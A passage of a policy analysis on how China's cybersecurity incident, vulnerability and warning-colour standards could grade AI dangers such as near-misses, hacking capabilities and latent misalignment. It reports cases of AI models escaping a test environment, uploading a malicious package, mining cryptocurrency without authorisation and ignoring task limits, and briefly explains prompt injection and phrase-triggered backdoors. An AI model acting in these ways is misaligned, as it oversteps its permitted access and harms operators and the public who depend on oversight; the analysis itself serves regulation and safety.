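The other is the catch-all at the end of each list, where the Chinese draft has only a list comma between "threat" and "impact". The comma doesn't show whether either alone is enough, because the *网络安全事件分级指南* uses it both ways elsewhere. It separates "stolen", "altered" and "forged", where any one is plainly enough, but also the items of a list joined by "and".

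China's official grading of data security incidents for banks and insurers is clearer, with an explicit "or" in "threat or impact" (威胁或者影响). It also uses "may lead to" (可能导致). For example, a leak of sensitive data can be major if it seriously threatens several institutions' operations and may force some of them to suspend business. Any leak of core data is especially major. The CAC could have chosen equally clear words if it had wanted a threat alone to suffice.

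A reasonable counterargument is that the word "threat" adds little unless a threat alone is enough, because an incident that has already had an especially serious impact on national security will nearly always threaten it too. The text can be read either way, and the CAC may never have considered the difference.

The choice matters a great deal for a near-miss that did a little damage, but not for a capability or a tendency, because the catch-all covers only incidents. If a threat alone is enough, a grader could decide that the PyPI package posed a "relatively serious" threat to the public interest. That would make the incident relatively major, and the operator would have to report it within four hours. If the clause requires an equally serious impact, the incident stays general and the CAC may never hear of it.

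A grader who took the generous reading would have little guidance, because the guide measures outages in minutes and losses in yuan but has no measure of how serious a threat is. It leaves some room for official judgement elsewhere. When an attacker has altered a website, provincial or higher cyberspace or police authorities can declare that illegal content has spread widely enough for a given level, whatever the number of views. But the content must already have spread, and the authorities have no similar power to declare that a threat is large enough.

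The duty to forecast does not help either, because it applies only to incidents that an operator already has to report. In CBL Translations' version, the forecast covers "potential additional harm", and "additional" implies that some harm has already occurred. The forecast can help officials handle a reported incident, but nothing in the measures lets it change the incident's level.

### The case for grading by consequences

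The method's main advantage in emergencies is that other people can check the result. An inspector who reads the logs a month later will find the same hours of downtime, but no log records how much damage a model might have done.

The reporting deadline also leaves little time to assess risk. An operator of critical information infrastructure has one hour to report, while its engineers are also trying to restore the service. They could not run the kind of experiments that Anthropic needed to understand Mythos 5 in that time. A risk grade based on Anthropic's first account in July would have relied on a diagnosis that the company revised in September.

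Grading by damage also helps officials send staff where they are needed most urgently. The police and the responsible departments have limited staff, and a hospital that cannot admit patients needs them immediately. Moonshot's test result could wait until the next day, or until a committee could review it. If officials graded alarming laboratory findings on the same scale as failing hospitals, they would have to choose between them during an emergency.

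Finally, an operator cannot get a lower level by predicting a quick recovery. A total stoppage of critical infrastructure that has lasted two hours is a major incident, even if the operator is certain that service will resume in five minutes. A grade based on expected harm would depend partly on the operator's forecast. The operator has the most to gain from an optimistic forecast, and officials would find it hard to contradict because the operator knows its systems best.

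Psychologists who study how people misuse outcomes accept part of this argument. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, point out that outcomes are useful evidence when the person who made a decision knew more than the person judging it, especially if the decision-maker has a motive to deceive. A regulator judging an AI developer is in that position. Outcomes are also informative when similar decisions recur. A regulator who sees thousands of data leaks learns which companies are careless, just as someone who draws repeatedly from an unfamiliar deck of cards learns how many are red.

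These are good reasons to keep the four levels for emergencies. They do not show that an ungraded danger is a small one.

### How outcomes distort judgement

Baron and Hershey tested whether people judge decisions by their outcomes even when they have no reason to. In their first experiment, 20 undergraduates judged medical decisions on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician chose a bypass operation for a 55-year-old man with chest pain. The operation would relieve the pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but 8% of patients died from it. The students had the same information as the physician. On average they rated the decision 0.85 when the man lived and −0.05 when he died.

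Across all the matched cases, a good outcome raised the rating by 0.70 points. The students rated the successful version higher in 44% of pairs, the failed version higher in 9%, and the two equally in the rest. The researchers later asked eight of the students whether outcomes ought to count. Seven said no, though all seven had shown the bias in their ratings.

Some students may have suspected that the physician knew something they did not. So in a later experiment, 40 people judged simple gambles and were told to assume that a fair roulette wheel had decided the results. One man turned down a guaranteed $200 for an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, people rated his decision 7.5 when he won and −6.5 when he lost.

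The last experiment set the outcome against the quality of the decision. Baron and Hershey asked 111 students to imagine that a classmate was choosing decks of cards for both of them, and that each would get $20 for a red card. One deck was half red and the other was a mystery. In one version, the classmate drew from the mystery deck first and then switched to the ordinary one. Switching makes more sense after a black card, which suggests that the mystery deck has fewer red cards, than after a red one. But the students' reactions followed the outcome. When the classmate drew red both times, 13 became more willing to let the classmate choose for them again and one became less willing. When the classmate drew black both times, three became more willing and 12 became less willing.

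The bias is sometimes small. In another experiment, the researchers stressed that the physician had no further information, and they left out the ratings of people who thought outcomes should count. The average difference fell to 2.9 points on the 60-point scale. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023) reports that the bias appeared again in a preregistered repeat of the first experiment with 692 people recruited online. The repeat compared separate groups, whereas each student in the original had judged both successes and failures.

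It is still not wrong to call a harmful incident worse than a harmless one, because an incident level measures damage, while Baron and Hershey's subjects were judging how well someone had decided. The problem arises when people use the level to decide which events deserve attention. The Chinese measures have this effect, because an operator must submit a closing report on causes, responsibility and lessons only for an incident serious enough to report. Baron and Hershey observe that people rarely set up a commission of inquiry into a decision that turned out well.

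Research on near-misses is more directly relevant. In *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students and NASA employees and contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions led to a successful mission, a failure, or a near-miss in which chance helped avert failure. Participants, including those from NASA, rated the near-miss manager about as highly as the successful one, and rated both significantly differently from the manager who failed.

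Dillon and Tinsley then tested whether near-misses change what people do next. In one experiment, they gave everyone data on failures and gave some people an extra paragraph about near-misses. In these studies, the people who knew about near-misses chose the riskier option more often. They felt safer at the same odds and acted on that feeling, without necessarily thinking that failure had become less likely. A developer could make the same mistake after an episode like Kimi K3's escape, by correctly estimating the chance of another one but worrying about it less because the last one did no harm.

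PsyPost describes similar evidence from aviation, a study in which participants read about pilots who took off into the same conditions but had different outcomes. Participants thought that pilots who crashed had made worse decisions and taken more risk than pilots whose flights were uneventful. They judged pilots who had a close call much like those who had no trouble.

Schneier (2015), in *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making*, reproduces the abstract of a later paper by Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin, which found that people underestimate later dangers when they see a near-miss as a disaster that did not occur. A procedure that gives a near-miss no level, or the same level as a trivial fault, encourages people to see it that way.

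Developers can still investigate a danger that receives no grade. Anthropic investigated its four cases at length, though no incident level required it to. But when the rules don't require an investigation, the developer's managers decide whether to conduct one, and they are as likely as anyone to assume a system is safe when only luck prevented harm.

### Sudden, very large or irreversible harm

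Grading by consequences works best when damage builds up slowly. If thieves copy a customer database over several days, the incident becomes relatively major when they reach the millionth record, and the operator can alert the authorities while most of the data is still safe. In a fast attack, the level may rise too late to be useful. GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run against AISI's hardest simulated network took 5 hours and 18 minutes. An ordinary operator that noticed such an attack at the start, graded it immediately and took the full four hours allowed to report it would do so about three-quarters of the way through the attack. In practice the operator would have even less warning, because an intruder still exploring a network has not yet caused an outage or a financial loss to measure.

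Very large harms raise a different problem because the record can look clean for a long time. If a type of near-miss has a 1% chance each time of costing 10 billion yuan, its average cost is 100 million yuan per event, the threshold for an especially major incident. After 20 such events, there is still an 82% chance that nobody has lost anything, in which case the record would contain 20 events without a grade. Baron and Hershey's card player can learn about the deck by drawing many cards, but a regulator cannot learn about rare catastrophes this way without eventually suffering one. For leaks of a few thousand records, by contrast, the incident history soon becomes a fair guide to the risk.

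A closing report has value because the operator can repair its systems and do better next time. Neither is possible after what Heino et al. (2024) call "ruin", a loss from which recovery is impossible, so a grade for this kind of danger is useful only if it comes before the harm.

Forecasts of rare disasters are also the hardest to check, so the argument for measuring only actual damage is strongest for the disasters that method handles worst. Some decisions must be made before better evidence is available. In the autumn of 2026, Moonshot had to decide whether to publish K3.1 Pro's weights, when the model had harmed nobody and every factor on the Chinese scale was zero. If someone uses the model in a serious attack next year, the victim's incident will be graded too late to affect that decision.

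## Could the "latent hazard" incident category hold them?

The standard has a category for the open database that the retailer's engineer found. The foreword to GB/T 20986-2023, formally the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Information security technology* (2023), lists three categories that were added when the total rose from seven to ten. One covers violations such as abuse of access rights. The other two cover latent hazards and abnormal behaviour, and neither name implies that harm has occurred.

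The latent hazard category (安全隐患事件) has three subclasses: network vulnerabilities (网络漏洞), network configuration compliance defects (网络配置合规缺陷) and other latent hazards. An unpatched flaw in a hospital's booking software is a network vulnerability. The retailer's misconfigured database has a configuration defect.

The abnormal behaviour category (异常行为事件) contains abnormal access, abnormal traffic and other abnormal behaviour. These names suggest activity that looks wrong, such as an account logging in from two distant cities within an hour, whether or not it turns out to be an attack. Unlike a latent hazard, which is a condition that may go unnoticed for years, abnormal behaviour has to happen before anyone can record it.

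Other countries' incident lists also include conditions of this kind. Austria's national computer emergency response team, CERT.at, uses a European taxonomy with a "Vulnerable" class. CERT.at's *Events Taxonomy* puts databases that anyone can reach without authorisation in that class, but says this isn't always intuitive.

### A category does not set a level

A category identifies what kind of incident has occurred, and a level ranks its severity. An engineer who files the open database as a configuration defect has chosen only its category. The level still depends on the affected object, business loss and social harm, and the last two are zero. If the grader accepts the database as an incident, it falls to the general level. A missing patch on an office print server and a model that can break into company networks would both get the same level.

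Appendix A of the standard sets out how the categories relate to the levels. It is "informative", meaning that it helps people apply the standard but adds no requirements. Whichever levels it pairs with latent hazards, a grader still has to work out the level of a particular case by the method in the main text. Appendix B, which gives each kind of incident a code for reporting and analysis, is "normative", so an organisation that follows the standard has to use it. The standard therefore requires the label for a latent hazard but does not require any link between that label and a level.

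Two local drafts show how officials and trade bodies apply the scale when little or nothing has been lost. One is a draft standard for Beijing's government departments, 北京市市场监督管理局's *Preparation guidelines for government departments' information security emergency plans* (2025), which includes a model emergency plan. Under the plan, an attack that installs a Trojan or back door in a system and leaves a "serious" latent hazard is a general incident. The plan also adds a fifth, lower level for incidents that a department manages by itself. That level covers minor data breaches, outages and equipment failures, but does not mention unexploited vulnerabilities.

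A trade association in southern China has gone further in a working draft of a voluntary standard on using AI to respond to data incidents. 广西电子商务企业联合会's *Technical Specification for AI Emergency Disposal of Network Data Asset Security Incidents* (2026) cites GB/T 20986-2023 as a basis for its grading but adds potential impact on national security and the public interest to the grading factors. Its top two levels include incidents that "may" endanger either one. An incident that involves only ordinary data and causes no substantial loss is graded "general", and the operator records it, issues a repair order and includes it in a monthly summary.

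The Guangxi draft has little authority, but it shows that drafters can add possible harm to the Chinese method while keeping the four levels. As written, it would be little help in grading AI dangers, because its levels depend on the importance of the data involved, and a hacking capability found in testing does not involve any particular data.

### Can a hazard be an incident?

The category also conflicts with the standard's definition of an incident, which requires harm and lists vulnerabilities and hidden dangers (漏洞隐患) only as possible causes. The standard therefore uses the same words for a cause of incidents and a type of incident.

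One way to reconcile the two is to reserve the category for hazards that have already done harm. Suppose a bug in a banking app shows customers each other's balances. The flaw exposed private data without an attack, so "network vulnerability incident" is a fair description. This reading fits the definition, but the category would cover few cases, because the standard already has a cyberattack subclass for the exploitation of vulnerabilities and an equipment subclass for technical failures. The drafters probably did not create a whole category for the few cases in between.

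A grader could instead stretch the meaning of harm by arguing that a database open to the whole internet has lost its confidentiality even if no stranger has looked at it. The wider adverse effect would still be missing, as with Kimi K3's escape.

On a bolder reading, the category is an unstated exception, under the legal principle that a specific rule prevails over a general one. The standard's scope partly supports this, because it includes monitoring and early warning as well as emergency response. The Beijing draft is inconsistent on whether a hazard is itself an incident. It suggests that departments write a handling manual for network vulnerability incidents, alongside manuals for viruses and natural disasters, but its model plan tells staff to repair a confirmed hazard quickly to prevent an incident, which implies that the hazard is not one yet.

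The category is most workable if read as a label for collecting and sharing information. Both were among the drafters' stated aims, and the codes in Appendix B support them. This reading also fits the national glossary of security terms, GB/T 25069-2022, on which the standard relies. The glossary defines an "information security incident" as one or more identified events that may harm an organisation's assets or operations. A hazard that has appeared in an identified event could therefore be an information security incident without being a cybersecurity incident in the stricter sense. On this reading, an AI developer could record a danger under the latent hazard code, but the code would not assign the danger a level or require the developer to tell anyone about it.

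None of these readings changes the reporting duty, because a category in a recommended standard cannot widen the binding definition in Article 12.

It is doubtful that a latent hazard counts as an incident, or that a threat alone is enough to meet the catch-all clause on threats in the CAC's grading guide. If both were true, a regulator could grade Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking ability as relatively major or higher before anyone misused it, but Article 12 would still exclude the finding from mandatory reporting.

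### The AI guide and the ITU draft

TC260 appears to have kept the latent hazard category in its generative AI guide. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2026) reports that the guide's ten categories come from GB/T 20986-2023, which has exactly ten.

The examples that commentators report from the guide fall outside this category. Zhang and colleagues mention AI-generated cyberattacks, model tampering and back doors, while Lexis China names content, data security and cyberattack incidents. *TC260 releases genAI content control standard* (2025), a summary by the consultancy Trivium China, mentions misinformation and cyberattacks among the risks. All of these involve an attack, a leak or harmful output, rather than a danger that a developer has only found in testing.

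A back door is the closest match to latent misalignment. An attacker can tamper with a model's training so that it behaves normally until it meets a particular phrase, and then misbehaves. Like a model with latent misalignment, it may do no harm for months. But GB/T 20986-2023 lists planting a back door as a cyberattack, so the attacker's act determines the category. That category does not fit a model that acquired a similar tendency in ordinary training, because there was no attacker.

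China is also helping to write international guidelines for managing security incidents in generative AI services. The guidelines, known as X.sim-genAI, are a working draft at the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecommunications. ITU's *2nd Revised baseline text for X.sim-genAI* (2026), dated 24 August, lists China's industry ministry, China Information Communication Technologies Group, the phone maker Vivo and South Korea's Soonchunhyang University as its sources. They submitted it for a meeting on 7 September.

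The ITU restricts the draft to registered users, and public sources don't show whether it includes latent hazards. Because its sponsors are Chinese, it probably borrows something from China's domestic standards. But under the industry ministry's own emergency plan, a data incident must also have caused harm, so the draft may not include the category. The draft is still under revision, so its sponsors could add AI hazards to it more easily than to a finished standard.

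### Fitting the AI dangers into the subclasses

Near-misses fit the existing subclasses fairly well, while capabilities and tendencies fit only the residual one.

| Danger | Closest subclass | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Fault behind a near-miss, such as an open internet connection | Configuration compliance defect | Repairing the fault may leave the model's behaviour unchanged |
| The near-miss itself, such as Kimi K3's escape | Abnormal access or traffic | The label gives no idea of how bad it could have been |
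| Dangerous capability | Other latent hazard | There may be no defect to repair |
| Latent misalignment | Other latent hazard | The developer cannot easily locate the fault or confirm its removal |

A near-miss usually needs two labels. In Kimi K3's case, the configuration flaw was the hazard and the escape was abnormal access. ROME's cryptocurrency mining would first be labelled abnormal traffic, which is what the engineers initially saw, and later unauthorised use of resources. In Anthropic's tests, the open internet connection was a configuration defect, and the malicious package that Claude Mythos 5 uploaded fits the standard's supply-chain attack subclass.

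A grader who used only the hazard label could mark the case "resolved" once Anthropic closed the connection, even though Mythos 5's tendency to take harmful actions remained.

Dangerous capabilities are harder to fit into this category. A network vulnerability is a flaw that lets an attacker harm the system containing it, and a patch can fix it. K3.1 Pro's hacking ability mostly endangers other people's systems, and it comes from the coding skill that Moonshot meant the model to have, so there may be no flaw to patch.

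A flaw in the safeguards around a capability, unlike the capability itself, is a vulnerability in the ordinary sense. If a user finds a phrase that switches off a chatbot's filter for malware requests, the provider can reproduce the flaw, repair it and test the repair. A grader could put the broken filter in the existing subclass, but the model's ability to write malware would fit only under "other latent hazard". This distinction disappears when a developer publishes a model's weights, because anyone who downloads them can remove the safeguards.

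Latent misalignment looks more like a defect, because the developer did not want it. But engineers can trace a vulnerability to a faulty line of code or a wrong setting, whereas Anthropic could not identify a single root cause for Mythos 5's behaviour. It also could not patch the model and consider the problem solved, because the newer models still took severe actions in about 30% of simulated runs.

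"Other abnormal behaviour" may not cover a model that has always misbehaved, because security tools usually define abnormal by comparison with a baseline. Under the Guangxi draft, a monitoring system spends at least 30 days establishing a baseline of normal activity, updates it every week, and raises a warning if, for example, data exports exceed 300% of the historical average. Such a system might detect a sudden change in Mythos 5's conduct, but it would not flag a tendency the model had shown since its first day, because that tendency would be part of the baseline.

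### The smallest useful amendments

TC260 could start by adding two subclasses to the latent hazard category, one for dangerous capabilities and one for misaligned tendencies. Near-misses would not need a new subclass. The change would be easiest to make in the generative AI guide, which TC260 took about nine months to move from draft to final text. The incident standard went 16 years between editions, and changing it would also require new codes in Appendix B.

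With the new labels, Moonshot's and Z.ai's findings about their models' hacking skills would be filed together. Regulators could then count such findings, notice when several developers reported the same danger, and pass on methods for reducing it. Regulators could not do this reliably if each developer wrote its own description under "other".

Somebody would have to decide when a capability becomes a hazard. Any model that writes code can help a hacker a little. They would have to decide, for example, whether to count Kimi K3's much lower score on Moonshot's test as a hazard along with K3.1 Pro's. Without a threshold, the subclass would fill with trivial findings, but a threshold would give developers a reason to choose tests on which their models score just below it. The labels also wouldn't change how severity is graded, so a model that barely crossed the threshold would look the same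 in the records as a far more dangerous one.

A separate level table, used only for latent hazards, would address severity by replacing realised losses with measures such as what a model can do, how many people can obtain it and how well its safeguards work. Chinese authorities have written special tables before, such as the one for data incidents at banks and insurers. Work-safety regulators also have criteria for hazards themselves. *51个行业领域重大事故隐患判定标准和重点检查事项汇编* (普陀区安全生产委员会办公室, 2024), from a Shanghai district's safety office, collects such criteria from 51 sectors.

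Some of the testing needed for an AI table already exists in China. Zhang and colleagues describe a November 2025 report in which the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government-affiliated institute, evaluated 15 code-generating models and rated two as high risk. One concern was how often people without professional skills could use a model to produce complete attack code. The institute could calculate this measure of possible harm before anyone had been harmed.

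A table would be harder to check than the present method. It could also cause confusion if TC260 reused the four existing names, because a "major" hazard might need a careful review over several weeks, while a major incident needs staff to respond within the hour. Separate names would help only if the two scales were independent. The Guangxi draft grades its warnings as urgent, high, medium or low, but bases those grades on the incident's level, so the warnings have the same gaps as the incident grading.

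The most far-reaching amendment would exempt latent hazards from the harm requirement. Adding one sentence to the standard's definition would do this and end the definition's contradiction with the category. If the CAC made a matching change to Article 12, it could also require developers to report some hazards.

An unrestricted exception would make every unpatched computer in China an incident. Companies would either fill their records with these entries or ignore the rule, and serious AI findings would be hard to pick out. TC260 could avoid most of this by limiting the exception to the new AI subclasses, but it would then have to explain why an AI hazard counts as an incident when an equally dangerous flaw in a power station's software does not.

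The definition also appears outside the standard, in Article 12, the Beijing draft and a 2024 association standard for monitoring products, which makes small changes to it for critical infrastructure. Each of these documents would still require harm until its own drafters revised it, so for some years the same finding could be an incident under one document but not another.

Defining an incident by possible harm, as China's national glossary does, would be a milder change. The glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, has a similar definition of a cyber incident, and its *event* entry includes actions through an information system or network that have an actual or potential effect. Either wording would cover Kimi K3's escape, because the model did something that could have caused damage. Neither would clearly cover K3.1 Pro's test score, since the US wording requires an action and the Chinese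 glossary requires an identified event.

The amendments also depend on one another. If TC260 added only the exception, AI hazards would become incidents, but nearly all of them would be graded at the general level, which is below the reporting threshold. New subclasses would make those incidents easier to sort but wouldn't identify the dangerous ones. Only the level table could do that, and TC260 could publish it without classifying hazards as incidents.

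## How does Chinese cybersecurity rate vulnerabilities and threats before damage is done?

Chinese cybersecurity already has two scales for rating dangers before they cause harm, without classifying them as incidents. Software companies, network operators and vulnerability databases use one to grade flaws. Government departments use the other, a set of four colours, to warn of incidents that may happen. Both scales predate today's AI models.

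### Grading a software flaw

GB/T 30279-2020 sets out the method for rating vulnerabilities. The State Administration for Market Regulation issued it in November 2020 to replace two older standards, and it took effect in June 2021. A draft guide to detecting and repairing vulnerabilities, published in Guangxi in April 2026, still cites this edition, so the edition is probably current.

The standard sorts flaws by type into code problems, configuration errors, environmental problems and others. To grade a flaw, it uses three inputs:

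- exploitability, or how easily an attacker could use the flaw;
- impact, or how badly an attack would damage the system that has the flaw;
- environment, which includes where the flaw is and how far the techniques for exploiting it have developed.

Each input has several indicators, and a grader assigns each indicator a value by hand. Lookup tables then convert these values into a rating for each input (the environmental rating, for example, runs from 1 to 9), and another table combines the ratings into a grade.

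A vulnerability can receive two kinds of grade. The technical grade combines exploitability and impact, and describes how dangerous the flaw is in a particular product. The comprehensive grade also considers the environment where the product runs. A flaw in booking software has the same technical grade wherever the software runs, but its comprehensive grade could be higher on a hospital's public website than on a training computer with no internet connection.

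Both grades use the same four levels:

| Level | What the flaw could do to the system that has it |
|---|---|
| Super-risk (超危) | Easily cause particularly serious consequences |
| High-risk (高危) | Easily cause serious consequences |
| Medium-risk (中危) | Cause ordinary consequences, or serious ones with more difficulty |
| Low-risk (低危) | Cause slight consequences, or worse ones only with difficulty |

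A flaw can be graded before anyone has exploited it. The definitions combine how severe the consequences could be with how hard they are to cause, so they are the closest thing in Chinese cybersecurity to a forward-looking risk grade. But difficulty is only a rough substitute for probability, because attackers may ignore an easily exploited flaw in a product that hardly anyone uses.

### A flaw in PHP

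A November 2026 case shows how the inputs work. Technical details of a flaw in PHP, a programming language used by many websites, leaked before an official patch was available. China's Ministry of State Security said in a public notice that an attacker without an account or password could send a specially written request to run any code on a server and take control of it.

The flaw's exploitability was therefore high, and so was its impact, because an attacker who controls a server can steal, alter or encrypt its data. Under the standard, a flaw that can easily cause serious consequences is at least high-risk, and this one would be super-risk if the consequences were particularly serious. The ministry called it 高危, the name of the standard's second level. But the word is also ordinary Chinese for "high-risk", and the notice does not cite the standard, so the ministry may not have been applying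 it.

Within hours of the leak, automated scanning for vulnerable servers increased and attack tools began to circulate. This would raise the environmental rating, and perhaps the comprehensive grade, although the faulty code had not changed. The ministry warned that the danger is greatest between a leak and the installation of a patch.

CNVD, a national vulnerability database, and NVDB, a platform belonging to the industry ministry, both issued risk alerts. According to the law firm 汉坤 (2026), companies must also file a report with NVDB within two days when an incident involves a flaw in a network product. Such alerts identify what operators need to fix and are separate from the colour system. The state security ministry's notice does not mention a colour.

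Several countries took government and company websites offline as a precaution, which interrupted online services. If a Chinese city did the same, the shutdown might itself count as an incident. A city government portal that is unreachable for two hours meets a threshold for a relatively major incident, and the CAC's threshold makes no exception for deliberate shutdowns. The city could argue that switching off its own website was not "harm", but it would have to do so while the reporting deadline approached.

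### Four warning colours

The colours belong to China's general emergency system. The National Overall Emergency Response Plan, released in February 2025, defines an emergency as a sudden event that has caused or may cause serious harm to society and that requires an emergency response. The plan covers cybersecurity and data security incidents. Zhang and colleagues point out that it also lists AI security among the areas needing "mass monitoring and prevention", alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. An event can count as an emergency under the plan before it causes harm, whereas the CAC's Article 12 requires actual harm.

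Officials choose a warning's colour by how urgent the situation is, how it is developing and how much harm it could do, CCTV reported in April 2025. Red is the highest level, followed by orange, yellow and blue. The response to a warning may include suspending work, production, classes or transport.

The detailed method for cybersecurity is in GB/T 32924-2016, a recommended standard that took effect in March 2017 and that a standards retailer still listed as valid in March 2026. It covers both incidents and threats. The industry ministry's 2017 measures on threats to the public internet also cover both, defining threats to include latent hazards as well as incidents, as long as they may harm the public or already have. An official who issues a warning therefore does not need to decide whether a hazard can count as an incident.

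A grader combines the importance of the object that needs protection with the damage it may suffer. Damage includes lost functions, interrupted business, leaked or altered data, and the cost of recovery. The combinations produce these colours:

| Importance of the object | Very severe damage | Severe damage | Large damage | General damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very important | Red | Orange | Yellow | Yellow |
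| Important | Orange | Yellow | Yellow | Blue |
| General | Yellow | Yellow | Blue | Blue |

The table closely resembles the one in the 2007 incident standard, with possible damage in place of actual losses.

The Hangzhou retailer's open database scored zero on every CAC threshold, but this standard would rate it yellow. A customer-service chatbot is a general object. The standard's examples of severe damage include a large leak of personal information without financial details, which fairly describes 1.2 million names and phone numbers. Severe damage to a general object is yellow, which corresponds to a relatively major incident, the level the leak would have reached if the attacker had succeeded. The rating would apply only until the engineer fixed the database, because there would then be nothing to warn about.

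The PHP flaw falls between two of the standard's examples. One example of severe damage is the disclosure of a flaw that lets an attacker run commands remotely. An example of very severe damage is the disclosure of a flaw that involves administrator privileges, when automated attack tools have appeared and passwords or bank card numbers could leak. The warning for an ordinary website is yellow in both cases, but for a very important system it is orange if the damage is severe and red if it is very severe.

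The table does not include probability. "May cause" could describe a 1% chance or a 90% chance, and the colour would be the same. A cautious official could issue a red warning for almost any flaw in a power grid based on its worst possible outcome, which a less cautious official could dismiss as far-fetched. In this respect the colours reflect risk less well than the vulnerability levels, which at least account for how difficult a flaw is to exploit.

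Half of the 12 combinations are yellow. These include both general damage to a very important system and very severe damage to an ordinary one, so two yellow warnings can be for quite different dangers.

### Issuing and lifting a warning

Xinhua's *China introduces emergency cybersecurity plan* (2017) reports that the national plan of June 2017 set four levels of warning and response according to the threat. Local governments then wrote their own versions. In Shanghai's version, each warning colour corresponds to the "occurrence or possible occurrence" of an incident of the matching level, according to the English text from Shanghai Municipality (2019). A red warning can therefore mean that a disaster may happen or already has. The city of Guangyuan has separate response procedures for red and orange, and one procedure for both yellow and blue.

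The industry ministry's 2024 plan for data security incidents, in force since November of that year, separates the two more cleanly. Its colours apply only to incidents that may happen, and its four response levels apply to those that have. It also sets out who does what:

| Colour | Incident that may happen | Who issues the warning | Main response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | Especially major | The ministry's data security body, with approval from the ministry's leading group; the national data security coordination office is also informed | As for yellow and blue, plus extra staff on duty, a plan for prevention and response, and technical teams on standby |
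| Orange | Major | The same body, with the same approval | The same as for red |
| Yellow | Relatively major | The local industry regulator | Companies concerned monitor the risk and report on it; technical teams track it; experts propose remedies |
| Blue | General | The local industry regulator | The same as for yellow |

Each warning must state its colour and starting time, the possible scope and harm, the precautions to take and the deadline for taking them. The issuing authority must change the colour as the situation develops and promptly lift the warning once it judges that an incident can no longer happen or that the risk is gone.

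Regulators choose a colour by considering urgency, the direction of events, the amount of data, knock-on effects and actual harm. They can consult experts and companies when necessary. Under the plan, regulators and companies should also analyse how likely a risk is to cause an incident. But there is no formula for combining that likelihood with the other factors, so two groups of experts could reasonably choose different colours.

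Under the ministry's plan, a company that believes a relatively major or worse data incident may happen must tell the local regulator immediately. The CAC's measures set the same threshold but apply it only once harm has occurred. If the ministry's plan had covered an online shop's customer data, the retailer's engineer might have had something to report.

The plan's incident levels cover possible harm, since each ends with a clause for other cases that cause "or may cause" harm or effects of matching severity. This wording is clearer than the CAC's, which has an ambiguous comma between "threat" and "impact". But the plan's definition of an incident still requires harm, so the clause is most useful when an incident has done a little damage and could do much more.

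These rules may soon change. According to a 2026 notice from Shanghai's emergency management bureau, a new national round of work on emergency plans has begun. The bureau asked city departments to review any specialised plan more than two years old by the end of March 2026 and, in principle, to finish revisions by the end of the year. Officials could use these revisions to add AI without rewriting the incident standard. TC260 could also revise its generative AI guide, which has a monitoring and early warning stage but does not apply its four severity levels there.

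### Rating a model that can hack

The vulnerability standard cannot directly grade Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking ability. The standard's levels depend on consequences for the "target object", meaning the system that has the flaw, but K3.1 Pro mainly endangers other systems. Even if a grader listed the ability as a flaw under "others", it could do almost no damage to K3.1 Pro itself.

K3.1 Pro could still change the grades of other flaws. A flaw is medium-risk if an attacker can cause serious damage through it only with difficulty. If anyone can download a model that makes the attack easy, the same flaw fits the definition of high-risk. Staff at CNVD or NVDB could test K3.1 Pro on the flaws in their databases and regrade those it made easier to exploit. Operators would then know what to patch first. The number of grades that rose would be a rough measure of how dangerous the model was, though K3.1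 Pro itself would have no official grade.

A colour warning suits a dangerous capability better, because the table is based on the system under threat. Suppose officials had wanted to warn Chinese organisations before Moonshot published the weights. One of the standard's examples of severe damage is an organised, targeted attack that causes a long interruption. The warning would be orange for a very important system, such as a power company's control network, and yellow for an ordinary retailer. The notice could list the patches to install and set a deadline. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre did something similar, without a colour, when it told organisations to reassess their resilience after GPT-6.2 Astra's test results came out.

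Deciding when such a warning should end is harder. Regulators lift a warning when the risk is gone, but copies of K3.1 Pro will remain in circulation for years, and stronger open models will probably follow. Operators would soon ignore a permanent orange warning, but if regulators lifted it while the risk remained, operators might think the model had become harmless.

Colour-coded warnings are therefore most useful when the danger changes suddenly, for example when a developer publishes a model's weights or someone finds a way around its safeguards. Z.ai delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks, and a warning during that delay would have given operators time to prepare. For the long period after a release, a regulator would need a standing grade for the model itself, perhaps based on capability thresholds like those in frontier safety policies.

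### Rating a close call

A near-miss often exposes an ordinary flaw that the vulnerability standard can grade, such as the configuration errors behind the Claude and Kimi K3 cases. The grade might be too low, though, because the standard measures impact on the system that has the flaw, and damage to a test network is usually minor. In these cases, the greater danger was to companies elsewhere on the internet.

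A grader could try to make up for this in the environmental rating by treating a vulnerability in the security controls around a capable AI agent as more dangerous than the same vulnerability around an office printer. But this would affect only the comprehensive grade, and the technical grade would be the same for both.

Colour-coded warnings are useful while a near-miss is still unfolding. A warning could have stopped programmers from installing Claude Mythos 5's malicious package, but officials would have had to learn of the package, agree on a colour and publish the warning within the hour it was online. Automatic alerts suit threats this fast-moving better, and officials can choose a colour later if the threat continues.

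Regulators cannot use a warning to record how close a danger came to causing harm once it has passed. Suppose an AI agent nearly shuts down a city's water supply, and engineers fix the cause the same afternoon. Regulators would have no reason to issue a warning the next day, even if this was the most serious near-miss of the year. If they thought other cities had the same fault, they could warn those cities, but the warning's colour would show how serious a future incident could be, not how serious the near-miss was. To compare near-misses over time, regulators would need a scale that grades past events by the harm they could have done.

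### Rating a tendency to misbehave

Some AI flaws fit the vulnerability standard well. The code problems it lists include injection, in which a program misinterprets a user's input because it doesn't filter out special elements. Prompt injection is similar. An attacker hides instructions in a web page or email, and an AI agent follows them as if they came from its user. A grader could assess how easy the attack is and how it affects the agent's system, much as with the PHP flaw.

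Exploitability is a poor measure of latent misalignment because it assumes an attacker, and no attacker encouraged Mythos 5 to upload its package. A grader could instead use the frequency of misbehaviour, such as Mythos 5's 80% rate in simulations. This would arguably be a better input because it is close to a probability, but TC260 would have to write new tables for it.

Regulators could apply the colour table to a misaligned tendency with little change, if they knew where the model was in use. A model that sometimes ignores the limits of its task could justify a red warning for a power grid whose controls it operates, and a yellow or blue one for a shop where it answers customers' emails. Each organisation would then know how seriously to take the threat. A developer that sells access to its model can help identify the organisations that use it, but nobody has a complete list of the people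 who have downloaded an open-weight model.

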